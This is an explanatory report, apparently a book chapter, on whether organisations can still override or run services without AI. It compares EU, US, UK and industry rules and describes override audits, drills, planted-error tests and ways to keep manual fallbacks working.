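Some rules require deployers to keep a human override. Others require them to keep a service running when a system fails, which often takes the same people and skills. The two sets of rules developed separately. Rules on trustworthy AI, such as the EU's AI Act, cover whether a system is safe, fair and properly overseen. Rules on operational resilience, which are strictest in finance, cover whether a service would survive the loss of something it depends on, such as an AI model or an office building.

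Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a firm can satisfy all the AI rules and still fail the resilience rules. Suppose a bank replaces the fixed rules it uses to monitor payments with a machine-learning model and retires the old software. The model may be accurate, fair, documented and supervised, but if it fails, the bank has no other way to monitor payments. People who review only the model's quality have no reason to notice the missing backup.

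Shelby, who works in Oxford's computer science department, blames the gap partly on how firms are organised. Data scientists and AI committees handle trustworthiness, operations managers handle resilience, and the two groups rarely share a list of systems. This explanation is plausible, though the paper includes no figures to support it. The main claim is about what the rules require, so readers can check it against the texts.

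### Overriding and stopping under the AI Act

The Act's rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. For insurance, the Act names only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so the hypothetical insurer's system for settling water damage claims would probably not count as high-risk.

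The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out most of what an overseer must be able to do. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The AI Act therefore covers both case-level and system-level overrides, but it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

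A system can reach a safe state and still leave people without a service. A claims system that stops cleanly has halted safely in the technical sense, even if it leaves 8,500 customers waiting.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

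The duty to suspend is the best evidence for Shelby's argument. Suspension is workable only if the deployer can manage without the system, but neither article requires the deployer to have another way to do the work. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. A city that uses AI to decide who gets emergency housing could dismiss most of its caseworkers, keep a few competent overseers, and still comply with both articles. If it then found a dangerous fault, it would be legally required to suspend the system, but it would have hardly anyone to assess the applications.

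Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. But these plans are an option for providers and concern the technical system, so they wouldn't ensure that the city has caseworkers.

Financial institutions that comply with the governance rules in EU financial law automatically meet the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. Nothing in the two articles allows them to meet the financial rules by complying with the Act.

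Article 26 doesn't specify how a deployer should show that its overseers are competent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough. It shouldn't be, because Article 26 requires actual competence and a chart shows only who holds which post. However, Article 26 doesn't require deployers to test what happens when they switch the system off.

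### The delay until December 2027

These duties don't bind deployers yet. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Shelby's paper describes their postponement as a provisional deal that still needed formal adoption. The EU has since adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July.

The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

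Many systems will remain exempt for longer, because the rules apply to a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that starts using an established hiring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without any of these oversight duties. Providers of systems built on language models often replace the model, so whether these systems remain exempt will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

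A related duty, in force since February 2025, originally required deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Omnibus weakened it, and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The duty covers knowledge of AI, not of the work the AI does. The Finnish accountants could have mastered their program and still not known about the step they missed.

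### NIST's voluntary framework

Many organisations use the AI framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as a reference. Under Manage 2.4 of its *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results don't match their intended use. They should also assign responsibility for doing so and make sure those responsible understand it. Other provisions cover operators' proficiency, appeals and overrides, and contingency plans for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers.

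Shelby counts this framework among the AI rules that neglect resilience, which is a little unfair. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, a copy of NIST's advice on the provision, recommends reviewing the procedures for bypassing an AI system, including backup systems that keep operations going. An organisation that followed this advice would have made good progress towards a fallback.

The NIST framework is voluntary. Its provisions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may pick the ones that suit them. Its guidance on non-AI alternatives is also fairly weak. *Manage*, part of the companion playbook, suggests setting up processes for considering methods that are not automated. A deployer could follow that advice by considering the manual workflow and still decide to close it.

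The tests in the framework mostly cover software. For example, NIST wants organisations to demonstrate that an AI system can fail safely, but not that staff could take over afterwards. The same is true of a newer NIST draft. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft calls for organisations to define when they would disable an AI system's autonomy and to test their backups of critical AI assets regularly. A backup copy of a model is useful after a cyberattack, but it doesn't help a deployer that has stopped trusting the model.

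NIST is revising the framework. In April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced plans for a version for critical infrastructure, where a clearer duty to keep a fallback would be most useful.

### How long a service may be disrupted

British financial regulators' operational resilience rules require a firm to first identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or largest disruption it can accept. The firm must then list the people, systems and suppliers that each service depends on, and show that it would stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Shelby notes that these duties have applied in full since 2025, and that the Financial Conduct Authority has confirmed they apply to AI like any other technology.

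Setting an impact tolerance can reveal a staff shortage that complying with the AI Act would not. Suppose the first hypothetical insurer comes under these rules and decides that it must settle every claim within five working days of receiving it. One Monday the head of claims suspends the AI system, leaving six adjusters to handle 1,000 claims a day. By the end of the following Monday they will have settled 900, so 100 of the first day's claims will be late.

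The insurer can also work out how many adjusters it would need. If the suspension lasts ten working days and the AI system then clears whatever is left, the hardest claims to settle on time are those that arrive on the fifth day, which are due by the tenth. By then the adjusters must have settled 5,000 claims, or 500 a day, which takes 20 adjusters at 25 claims a day each. The insurer would have to find 14 more adjusters, choose a longer tolerance and defend it to its supervisor, or find another fallback.

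The rules require firms to test whether they can stay within their tolerances, but the test can be a paper exercise. A manager who simply assumes that each adjuster can still settle 25 claims a day won't find out if the adjusters have forgotten how to value damage from a flood.

Resilience rules also have a gap, which Shelby describes. If the tolerance counts only hours or days of disruption, a service whose AI gives wrong answers on time appears to be working. The insurer's underpayments for water damage would never breach a five-day limit, but suspending the system to stop them would. The rule could therefore give the head of claims a reason to leave a faulty system running.

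Shelby proposes including correctness in the tolerance and deciding in advance how many errors count as a failure. The insurer might treat the service as disrupted once more than 3% of payments are wrong by £100 or more. Leaving the system on would then breach the tolerance too. But to apply such a limit, the insurer would have to value a sample of claims independently. Shelby also acknowledges that faults are much harder to detect in a model that a firm rents, because the provider may change it without notice.

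### Leaving a provider

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so the act's duties on risk management, testing and suppliers apply to it.

DORA goes further than the British impact tolerances by also covering the end of a contract. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another provider or back in-house. It must test these exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also test its continuity plans for technology failures at least once a year.

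An exit plan is most useful when the firm has time to carry it out. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models within about three and a half hours of a government order. An exit plan based on a contractual notice period would have failed that evening, and the firm would have needed its continuity plan instead.

A bank can also meet these duties by moving to another AI provider, which doesn't help if both providers' models make the same mistake.

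A single firm also can't see how many of its competitors depend on the same model. The EU and Britain both have regimes for supervising technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. Shelby expects the British authorities to bring major AI and cloud providers under their regime.

### Hospitals and unregulated businesses

The US contingency rule for health organisations mainly protects data. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the country's health privacy law, requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to plan for emergencies that damage systems holding electronic patient records. They must back up the records, be able to restore them, and have a way to access them in an emergency. They must also plan to continue critical processes in "emergency mode", but only those that keep patient data secure.

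A hospital could therefore comply fully and still have nobody left who reads scans well without AI. An outage at its AI provider might not trigger the plan, because the outage may not damage any patient records. The long-standing form of the rule also makes periodic testing of the plan "addressable", so an organisation may skip testing if it documents why testing wouldn't be reasonable and adopts a suitable alternative, if there is one.

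ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, is closer to what an override needs and suits any kind of organisation. An organisation that follows it works out how harm grows after an activity stops and when that harm becomes unacceptable, then plans how to resume the activity at a minimum level before that point. The organisation also gives named people the authority to start the plan, makes sure they are competent, and holds exercises at planned intervals.

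The standard is voluntary, although a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. Organisations also choose which of their activities it covers. A certificate therefore doesn't show that the organisation has ever practised running a particular service without AI. A buyer who cares about that should ask to see the exercise reports.

### Power stations and factories

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, written with seven other agencies, covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. It is the most thorough of these texts on human override.

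The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. To prevent this, it recommends training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. For example, an engineer who can feel that a pump is running hot can contradict a model that reports no problem. This training mostly preserves their ability to judge the AI, but the guidance also calls for staff to keep their operating skills and lists practice as one benefit of involving them in decisions.

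The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. This is probably easier for a power station than for the insurer, because the station's older control software may still be running underneath the AI. They also advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features, and to ask vendors whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. They recommend listing the components that rely on the AI as well as the AI itself, which would have led the second hypothetical insurer to its fraud program.

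The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." By itself, this statement could turn operators into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The agencies partly avoid this by also recommending safety thresholds and other points at which a person has to step in, because when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

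All of this is voluntary. The guidance also recommends testing the AI extensively, first on separate equipment and later in production, but it doesn't recommend that operators run a shift without the AI.

### Who has to test what

| Text | Conditions it covers | Does it bind? | Test or document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Control, readable information | Providers, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A design requirement, with no trial by the deployer |
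| AI Act, Article 26 | Authority, skill | Deployers, from the same dates | Actual competence, but no set test |
| NIST framework | Control, authority, skill, partly another way to do the work | No | Mainly documents, plus tests of the software |
| UK impact tolerances | Another way to do the work | Yes, for financial firms under the rules | A test, possibly on paper |
| DORA | Another way to do the work | Yes, for EU financial firms | A test, at least yearly for continuity plans |
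| HIPAA Security Rule | Access to patient records, but not the other conditions | Yes, for US health organisations | A plan, with testing "addressable" |
| ISO 22301 | Authority, skill, another way to do the work | Only through a contract | Regular exercises |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | All six, some only briefly | No | Tests of the AI, not of working without it |

Shelby's main claim holds for the AI Act and, less clearly, for NIST. Of these texts, only the two sets of financial rules already bind deployers and firmly require a test of whether the service could continue. Even under those rules, a bank might pass the test by switching to a second model instead of having its staff do the work.

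The binding rules cover time less than any other condition. The AI Act addresses it only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt. For other systems, a deployer could give a reviewer 100 decisions a day and three minutes for each without clearly breaking any of these rules. Article 26 entitles overseers to "necessary support", which might include a manageable workload. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying that article and could use them to settle whether it does.

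## How to audit whether an override still works

Few laws require deployers to check whether their staff could manage without an AI system, so an organisation that wants to know usually has to run its own test. It can do this in four stages: listing the AI components behind each service, identifying those that would be hardest to lose, checking those against the six conditions of a working override, and temporarily switching the AI off to measure what happens. Financial firms that already have to test their continuity plans can use the same exercise for both purposes.

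### Listing and sorting the components

The deployer lists every AI component that each important service relies on, including those built by its own staff, included in a vendor's product, or rented from a provider. Shelby warns that these lists are often incomplete, because a vendor may embed AI in a product or a project team may connect a model to a workflow without telling whoever keeps the list. The auditor can find some of the missing components by following a few real cases through the service and checking which software produced the result at each step.

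It helps to sort the list by provider as well as by service. In one of Shelby's examples, a single provider's model supports a customer service assistant and several internal tools, and also reads documents from new customers. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose all of them at once if it lost that provider.

Shelby then classifies each component by its criticality (how badly the service would suffer if the component failed) and by how easily the firm could do without it. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could fall back on something slower or simpler without AI, such as a manual process, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback. Together, these classifications give four tiers.

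| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, plan for exit and continuity, and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and make sure that critical services don't start to rely on it |
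| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

For an override audit, Tier 2 is too broad because it includes critical components whose only fallback is another AI model that may share the same fault. An auditor should therefore classify each critical component twice, first assuming the AI has stopped and then assuming it is still running but nobody trusts its answers.

### A bank retires its rules engine

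Shelby's example of a bank that monitors payments with a machine-learning model shows how a component can change tier. Suppose the bank handles two million payments a day. Its old rules engine flagged 1,000 of them as possible money laundering, for instance because a customer had made several cash deposits just below a reporting limit. The new model flags 400, finds more real cases, and recommends whether to close each alert or report it to the authorities. Sixty analysts, who can each examine eight alerts a day, make the decisions.

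While the bank keeps the old engine working, the model is critical but degradable, which puts it in Tier 2. If the bank decommissions the engine and has no other way to monitor payments, the model moves to Tier 1, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The 60 analysts can't replace the model because they can't look through two million payments.

Banks have good reasons to retire these engines. Celent's *HSBC* says the bank adopted a Google Cloud machine-learning system as its primary monitoring for money laundering. Celent's *Google Puts the ML into AML* reports that HSBC had deployed it in five of its 60 markets and shut down the old system there. In O'Donogue's *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, an HSBC manager said the bank now found more than twice as many cases to report as suspicious, and four times faster. Suspicious cases aren't proven crimes, but a bank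 with these results has little reason to keep paying for the old engine. HSBC may have kept some other fallback, so the shutdown alone doesn't put its model in Tier 1.

Suppose the hypothetical bank archives its engine instead of deleting it. The bank has decided that payments may go unmonitored for one day at most, and its IT department expects to restart the engine within hours. When the auditor asks for a demonstration, the restart takes six days, because the rules depend on a data field that disappeared when the payment format changed. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has documented it but let it decay. The bank's register lists the model as Tier 2, but it belongs in Tier 1 until somebody repairs the engine.

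A component can also change tier even if the software stays the same. Shelby puts a customer service assistant in Tier 2 as long as the firm has enough staff to answer the calls, and warns that cutting those jobs moves the assistant towards Tier 1. Deployers should therefore repeat the classification when they cut staff as well as when they replace a system.

### Testing the six conditions

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing oversight. A checklist is quick and cheap, but an auditor can tick "there is a stop button" without anyone having pressed it. In an empirical test, staff oversee the system for a set period while observers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct them properly. This gives much better evidence, but specialists have to design the test,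 and the results may not apply to a different setting. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. A deployer could also divide the work by tier, using practical tests for Tiers 1 and 2 and a checklist for the rest.

At the bank, practical tests of the six conditions might look like this.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Suspend the model in one region during a quiet hour | Analysts can no longer open or close alerts |
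| Authority | Show the night manager evidence of a fault and see whether she acts | She waits until a director is awake |
| Readable information | Ask analysts why the model flagged ten payments and check their answers against the files | They can only repeat the risk score |
| Skill | Have analysts judge old alerts without the model's recommendation | They agree with an expert panel less often than the bank has decided to accept |
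| Time | Time a sample of reviews and multiply by the daily caseload | The total is longer than the shift |
| Another way to do the work | Run yesterday's payments through the old engine | It doesn't start, or it produces more alerts than the team can examine |

The bank has to measure review time directly because it can't infer that time from the model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

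### Running the drill

A drill is a planned exercise in which staff run the service with the AI system switched off. Suppose the bank repairs its rules engine and plans a three-day drill. It first writes down what would count as a pass and what would make it stop early. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation without firm standards can justify almost any arrangement after the fact. Setting the pass criteria in advance makes this harder.

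The model keeps running during the drill, but the analysts can't see its results. Afterwards, a separate team checks whether the model flagged anything serious that the old engine missed, so that a major crime doesn't go unexamined because of the drill.

The bank records four things.

- **Time to take over** runs from the order to suspend the model until analysts are working on the engine's first alerts. It takes five hours, well within the limit of one day.
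- **Throughput** is the number of alerts the team completes. The engine explains less than the model did, so each analyst manages six a day instead of eight, and the team completes 360.
- **Error rate** comes from an expert panel that examines 100 of the decisions without seeing the analysts' answers. It finds 14 wrong. The bank shouldn't use the model's answers as the key, because in a real suspension nobody would trust them.
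- **Backlog** is the work left at the end. The engine produces 3,000 alerts in three days and the team completes 1,080, which leaves 1,920.

The backlog is the worst of these results. Once the model is back, the team can handle 480 alerts a day and receives 400, so clearing the backlog takes 24 working days. If the bank had measured only the time to take over, it would have called the drill a success.

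*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends rehearsing periods of degraded output as well as periods without the AI. Degraded output tests whether staff would notice a fault, which a drill doesn't test if it begins by announcing that the AI is off. The bank could feed faulty results into a training copy of the system and time how long it takes someone to object. Liu and colleagues also advise checking who solved the difficult cases. If the same specialist handled them all, the team may pass the drill but still fail when she is on holiday.

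### What a low override rate can mean

Between drills, the bank can track how often analysts reject the model's recommendations. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to log these overrides with the reasons. The override rate alone doesn't show whether analysts are checking the recommendations.

If analysts never reject a correct recommendation, the override rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong ones that analysts catch. A 1% override rate could mean that the model is wrong 1% of the time and analysts catch every mistake, or that it is wrong 5% of the time and they catch a fifth of its mistakes. The log would record four overrides a day in both cases, but in the second, 16 of the 400 decisions each day would still be wrong after review.

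An average can also combine careful and careless review. The ICO describes a recruitment process in which a manager carefully considers candidates with good scores but rejects those with low scores with a click. The regulator treats those rejections as fully automated decisions, even though a person clicked.

Reviewers' confidence isn't enough to show that an override still works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed those defects.

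The bank can estimate what share of the model's errors analysts catch by planting errors. It takes old alerts whose correct answers are known, attaches wrong recommendations, and mixes them in with the day's work. If analysts catch a fifth of the planted errors and the override rate is 1%, the model is probably wrong about 5% of the time. If they catch nearly all of them, the override rate is probably low because the model is rarely wrong. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The bank must also ensure that no planted recommendation takes effect.

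Anthropic used the same method to test whether developers would refuse a dangerous command. The ICO lists a related exercise, "mystery shopping", among its optional measures for checking that human review is meaningful.

### False bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for many years, although these screeners look for weapons in X-ray images rather than check an AI's answers. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The system records every hit and miss.

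Real bombs are extremely rare, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see, so the false images are meant to keep screeners alert as well as to measure how well they detect threats.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

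The scores were a less reliable measure of absolute performance, because screeners found more of the false items than the real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that in about one false image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The difference is small, but invented AI mistakes could be much more obvious than real ones, so the bank would do better to reuse mistakes its model has actually made.

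The airport needed about 100 images per screener to separate strong screeners from weak ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. As average scores rose over the four years, the number of images needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because screeners who nearly all score above 90% are hard to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

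Scoring each analyst would take the bank much longer than scoring the team. If it plants errors at a rate of 3%, the team sees 12 a day, or 300 in five weeks, which is enough to estimate its catch rate to within about five percentage points. Each analyst sees only one a week and would need about two years to reach 100. The bank should therefore use planted errors to judge the review process, not to rank its analysts.

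An audit that plants errors in the AI's output should also count how often analysts reject correct outputs, since an analyst who rejects everything catches every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart but missed more than half of the errors. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it missed something.

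Omissions are an even bigger problem for the bank, because analysts never see the payments that the model fails to flag. Planting errors among the alerts can't test for omissions, so the bank would have to examine a random sample of unflagged payments or, like the airport's covert testers, send some suspicious payments of its own.

### How many cases it takes to see a decline

Planted errors measure how well staff check the AI, but a bank that may have to switch the AI off also needs to know whether staff can still work without it. A gradual loss of that skill is hard to notice, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, where unaided detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

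*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) gives the standard formula for the number of cases needed in each period. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. These choices give the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

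A hospital would therefore need about 820 unaided examinations from before it introduced the AI and another 820 from afterwards. With 100 in each period, it would have only about a one in six chance of detecting the fall. The detection rate would have to drop to about 13% for the hospital to have an 80% chance with so few examinations.

The bank's panel found 14 errors in 100 decisions. If it finds 20 in next year's drill, the analysts may have become worse, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if they had not. To detect a change from 14% to 20% reliably, the panel would have to check about 610 decisions each time.

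Even that number may be too small. Gan warns that the formula assumes independent cases, and that clustered data, such as many decisions by the same few analysts, can reduce a study's power. Results for individual people are noisier still. In the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, one experienced doctor found polyps in 13 of 91 patients before using AI and in 13 of 47 after it was withdrawn. The doctor's detection rate almost doubled, but there were too few patients to safely conclude that the doctor had improved.

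A small drill is much better at finding something missing altogether. One attempt is enough to show that the old engine doesn't start. If staff have no instructions for one case in ten, a drill with 30 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one such case. An annual drill can therefore expose a broken procedure, but it will usually miss a slow loss of skill.

To track analysts' skill, the bank needs unaided decisions from ordinary work. If each analyst judged one alert a week before seeing the model's recommendation, the bank would have 610 decisions in just over ten weeks. Liu and colleagues recommend periodic unaided tasks for less experienced workers, to show whether the AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. Most of the extra work falls to the panel, which has to establish the right answers. The Norwegian trial avoided much of that work by using results that doctors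 already entered in a national quality registry.

### A proposal for petrochemical plants

One proposal would require petrochemical plants to show that they can run a unit safely for 24 to 72 hours without AI. AI there typically recommends settings, sorts alarms and predicts faults, while separate safety systems shut the equipment down if pressure or temperature gets too high. Switching off the AI leaves those systems and the operators' ordinary controls in place, so a plant can probably run this test more safely than an organisation whose AI does all the work.

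Under the proposal, the plant would define in advance what triggers a switch to manual operation, such as faulty sensor data or a recommendation that conflicts with what operators can see. Console operators could make the switch without waiting for a specialist AI team. The plant would measure their error rate, the share of staff who had taken part in a drill, and how long operators took to stabilise the unit, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. When the plant brought the AI back, people would keep control at first and compare its recommendations with their own decisions.

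The 72-hour length is a strength of the proposal. It covers nine eight-hour shifts, so the plant can't pass by putting its best crew on duty for an afternoon and also has to manage handovers, nights and tired staff.

But 72 hours is a round number, and a plant should base its target on how long it might be without the AI. When the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers waited nearly three weeks to regain access. A plant with older control software that it can run indefinitely may need only a short test of the switch, while one that relies on overtime should find out how long its staff can sustain the extra hours.

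This is still only a proposal. Its detailed example is an imagined exercise in which operators of a distillation column take much longer than expected to regain control. A real exercise should start in a simulator, because a mistake on a live unit could injure people.

### What an audit can miss

Announced drills probably make an organisation look better prepared than it is. Staff can reread the manual, managers can put their most experienced people on the rota, and the IT department can check the old software the day before. A bank could announce the month but not the day, and choose the participants at random. A completely unannounced drill would be more realistic but could cause harm in a hospital or a chemical plant.

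Drills are also a weak test of authority. By the time the drill starts, a director has already approved the suspension, and nobody will blame the night manager for lost business. In a real incident, she would have to decide herself, with incomplete evidence. The bank can learn more from its records of near misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends studying these, along with past reviews, to see whether reviewers could change the outcome. If three managers suspected a fault last year and none suspended the model, the bank should ask them why.

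The results also go out of date. A provider may update the model soon after the audit, or analysts who did well may leave. Langer and colleagues consider how often to repeat the tests an open question. It seems sensible to repeat the relevant test after any major change the deployer knows about.

The full procedure has had little testing in the field. Shelby's examples are invented, and the tiers depend on judgement, so two auditors could classify the same component differently. Liu and colleagues describe the causal evidence on resilience to AI as still emerging. The evidence is strongest for planted errors, but the large study of them covers one airport and didn't measure false alarms.

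To find out whether audits work, researchers would have to compare how quickly similar deployers with and without them recover when an AI system fails. For now, a failed drill is stronger evidence than a passed one. If the bank's engine doesn't start, the bank knows what to repair, but a successful drill shows only that the people on duty coped that time.

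## How to keep a fallback working

A deployer that finds a gap in its fallback has to pay to close it and keep paying to maintain the fallback, because staff forget skills they don't use and old software breaks when the systems around it change. Hardly anyone has tested ways to prevent these problems in organisations that use AI. Most of the evidence comes from aircraft, ships and hospitals, and from two large outages in November 2026.

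### Practising without the system

The least expensive way for staff to keep a skill is to use it on real work. In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in pilots' manual handling errors, and encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. On a clear day with little traffic, a pilot can switch off the autopilot while her colleague watches the instruments, and switch it back on if the workload rises. The practice adds almost no expense because the aircraft is making the trip anyway.

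Encouragement may not be enough, though. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked an adequate process for assessing pilots' manual flying skills, so the agency could hardly tell whether its advice had worked. A deployer needs to schedule hours for unaided work, because staff who also have quotas to meet will probably do little of it if it is merely permitted.

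Great Circle, a consultancy on handling IT incidents, has similar advice for engineers whose AI tools look after computer systems. It recommends that they install some updates by hand at low-risk times and hold exercises in which they trace a fault without the AI tools. One of its examples is software that adds servers when demand rises. The software works so well that nobody thinks about it, until it starts so many servers at once that they overwhelm the database, time out and start again. The engineers then have to reason about something they haven't dealt with for years. Great Circle offers no data for its advice, but it fits the simulator study in which airline pilots struggled more with reasoning than with hand-flying. Practice should therefore include working out what has gone wrong.

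Suppose the first hypothetical insurer has each of its six adjusters spend half a day a week settling ordinary claims without seeing the AI system's answers. Together they would settle about 75 claims a week. This would take a tenth of their time, worth £27,000 a year. The insurer should rotate the types of claim so that each adjuster values a flooded kitchen, for example, at least once a year. It should also rotate the people, because if one adjuster does all the unaided work, the insurer loses the skill when she leaves, as the Finnish accounting firm did when its expert user left.

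The US Navy revived celestial navigation after its officers had stopped using it. The Naval Academy dropped the subject in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning made it seem pointless, and brought it back in 2015 amid worries that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. A navigator measures the height of a star above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and works out the ship's position from printed tables. The position may be off by a mile or two, and clouds can make it impossible to get one, but the method is still a good fallback because jamming a satellite signal doesn't affect a sextant.

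The Academy could restart the course fairly easily because merchant officers had kept learning the skill for their licences. Many deployers would have no such outside teachers. The new course lasted only a few hours at first. That is enough to explain the principle, but an officer who has never taken a reading from a moving deck at night may not get a useful position when she needs one.

### Closing the old process in stages

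An exit criterion states what must be true before the deployer closes the next part of its old process. If managers write these criteria before they introduce the AI system, nobody can close a part just because little has happened there for a while. The hypothetical bank that monitors payments might write the following criteria.

| Step | What the bank must show first |
|---|---|
| Stop comparing the model with the old rules engine | The comparison covered a full year, including a change in the law or in payment formats |
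| Move some analysts to other jobs | Enough of them have agreed to come back in an emergency and still have working logins |
| Stop acting on the engine's alerts | The engine still runs, and staff have used it alone for three days |
| Delete the engine | Another fallback has passed the same drill |

The bank's engine took six days to restart because a data field had disappeared. To catch such faults sooner, the bank could run the engine every night on 1% of the day's two million payments. At its usual rate, the engine would flag about ten. If it flags none, something has almost certainly broken, and an engineer can look into it the next morning.

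The nightly test costs little, but someone has to keep the rules current and fix security flaws in the engine. The security work is getting more expensive because AI models now find so many flaws. Forlini (2026) mentions in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws exposed by one of Anthropic's models, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. For some deployers, a much simpler set of rules would be a better fallback than a full copy of the old software.

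A reserve of staff is also cheaper if its members have other jobs. The insurer needs 14 more adjusters to settle every claim within five working days during a ten-day suspension. It could recruit former adjusters who now work in sales or complaints, and have each spend two days a quarter settling claims. Those 112 working days a year would cost £22,400 at £200 a day, compared with £630,000 for 14 full-time adjusters. The weakness is that a single event, such as a big storm, can create extra work in claims and complaints at the same time, so the complaints department will need its people too.

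An insurer that can't find reserve staff can agree in advance to offer a reduced service. Six adjusters can settle 150 of the 1,000 daily claims, so the insurer has to decide which ones. The claim form could ask whether the customer can still live in the home, and the insurer can sort forms by that answer without AI. If 100 customers say no, the adjusters can settle those claims and 50 others, while everyone else gets a fixed advance payment.

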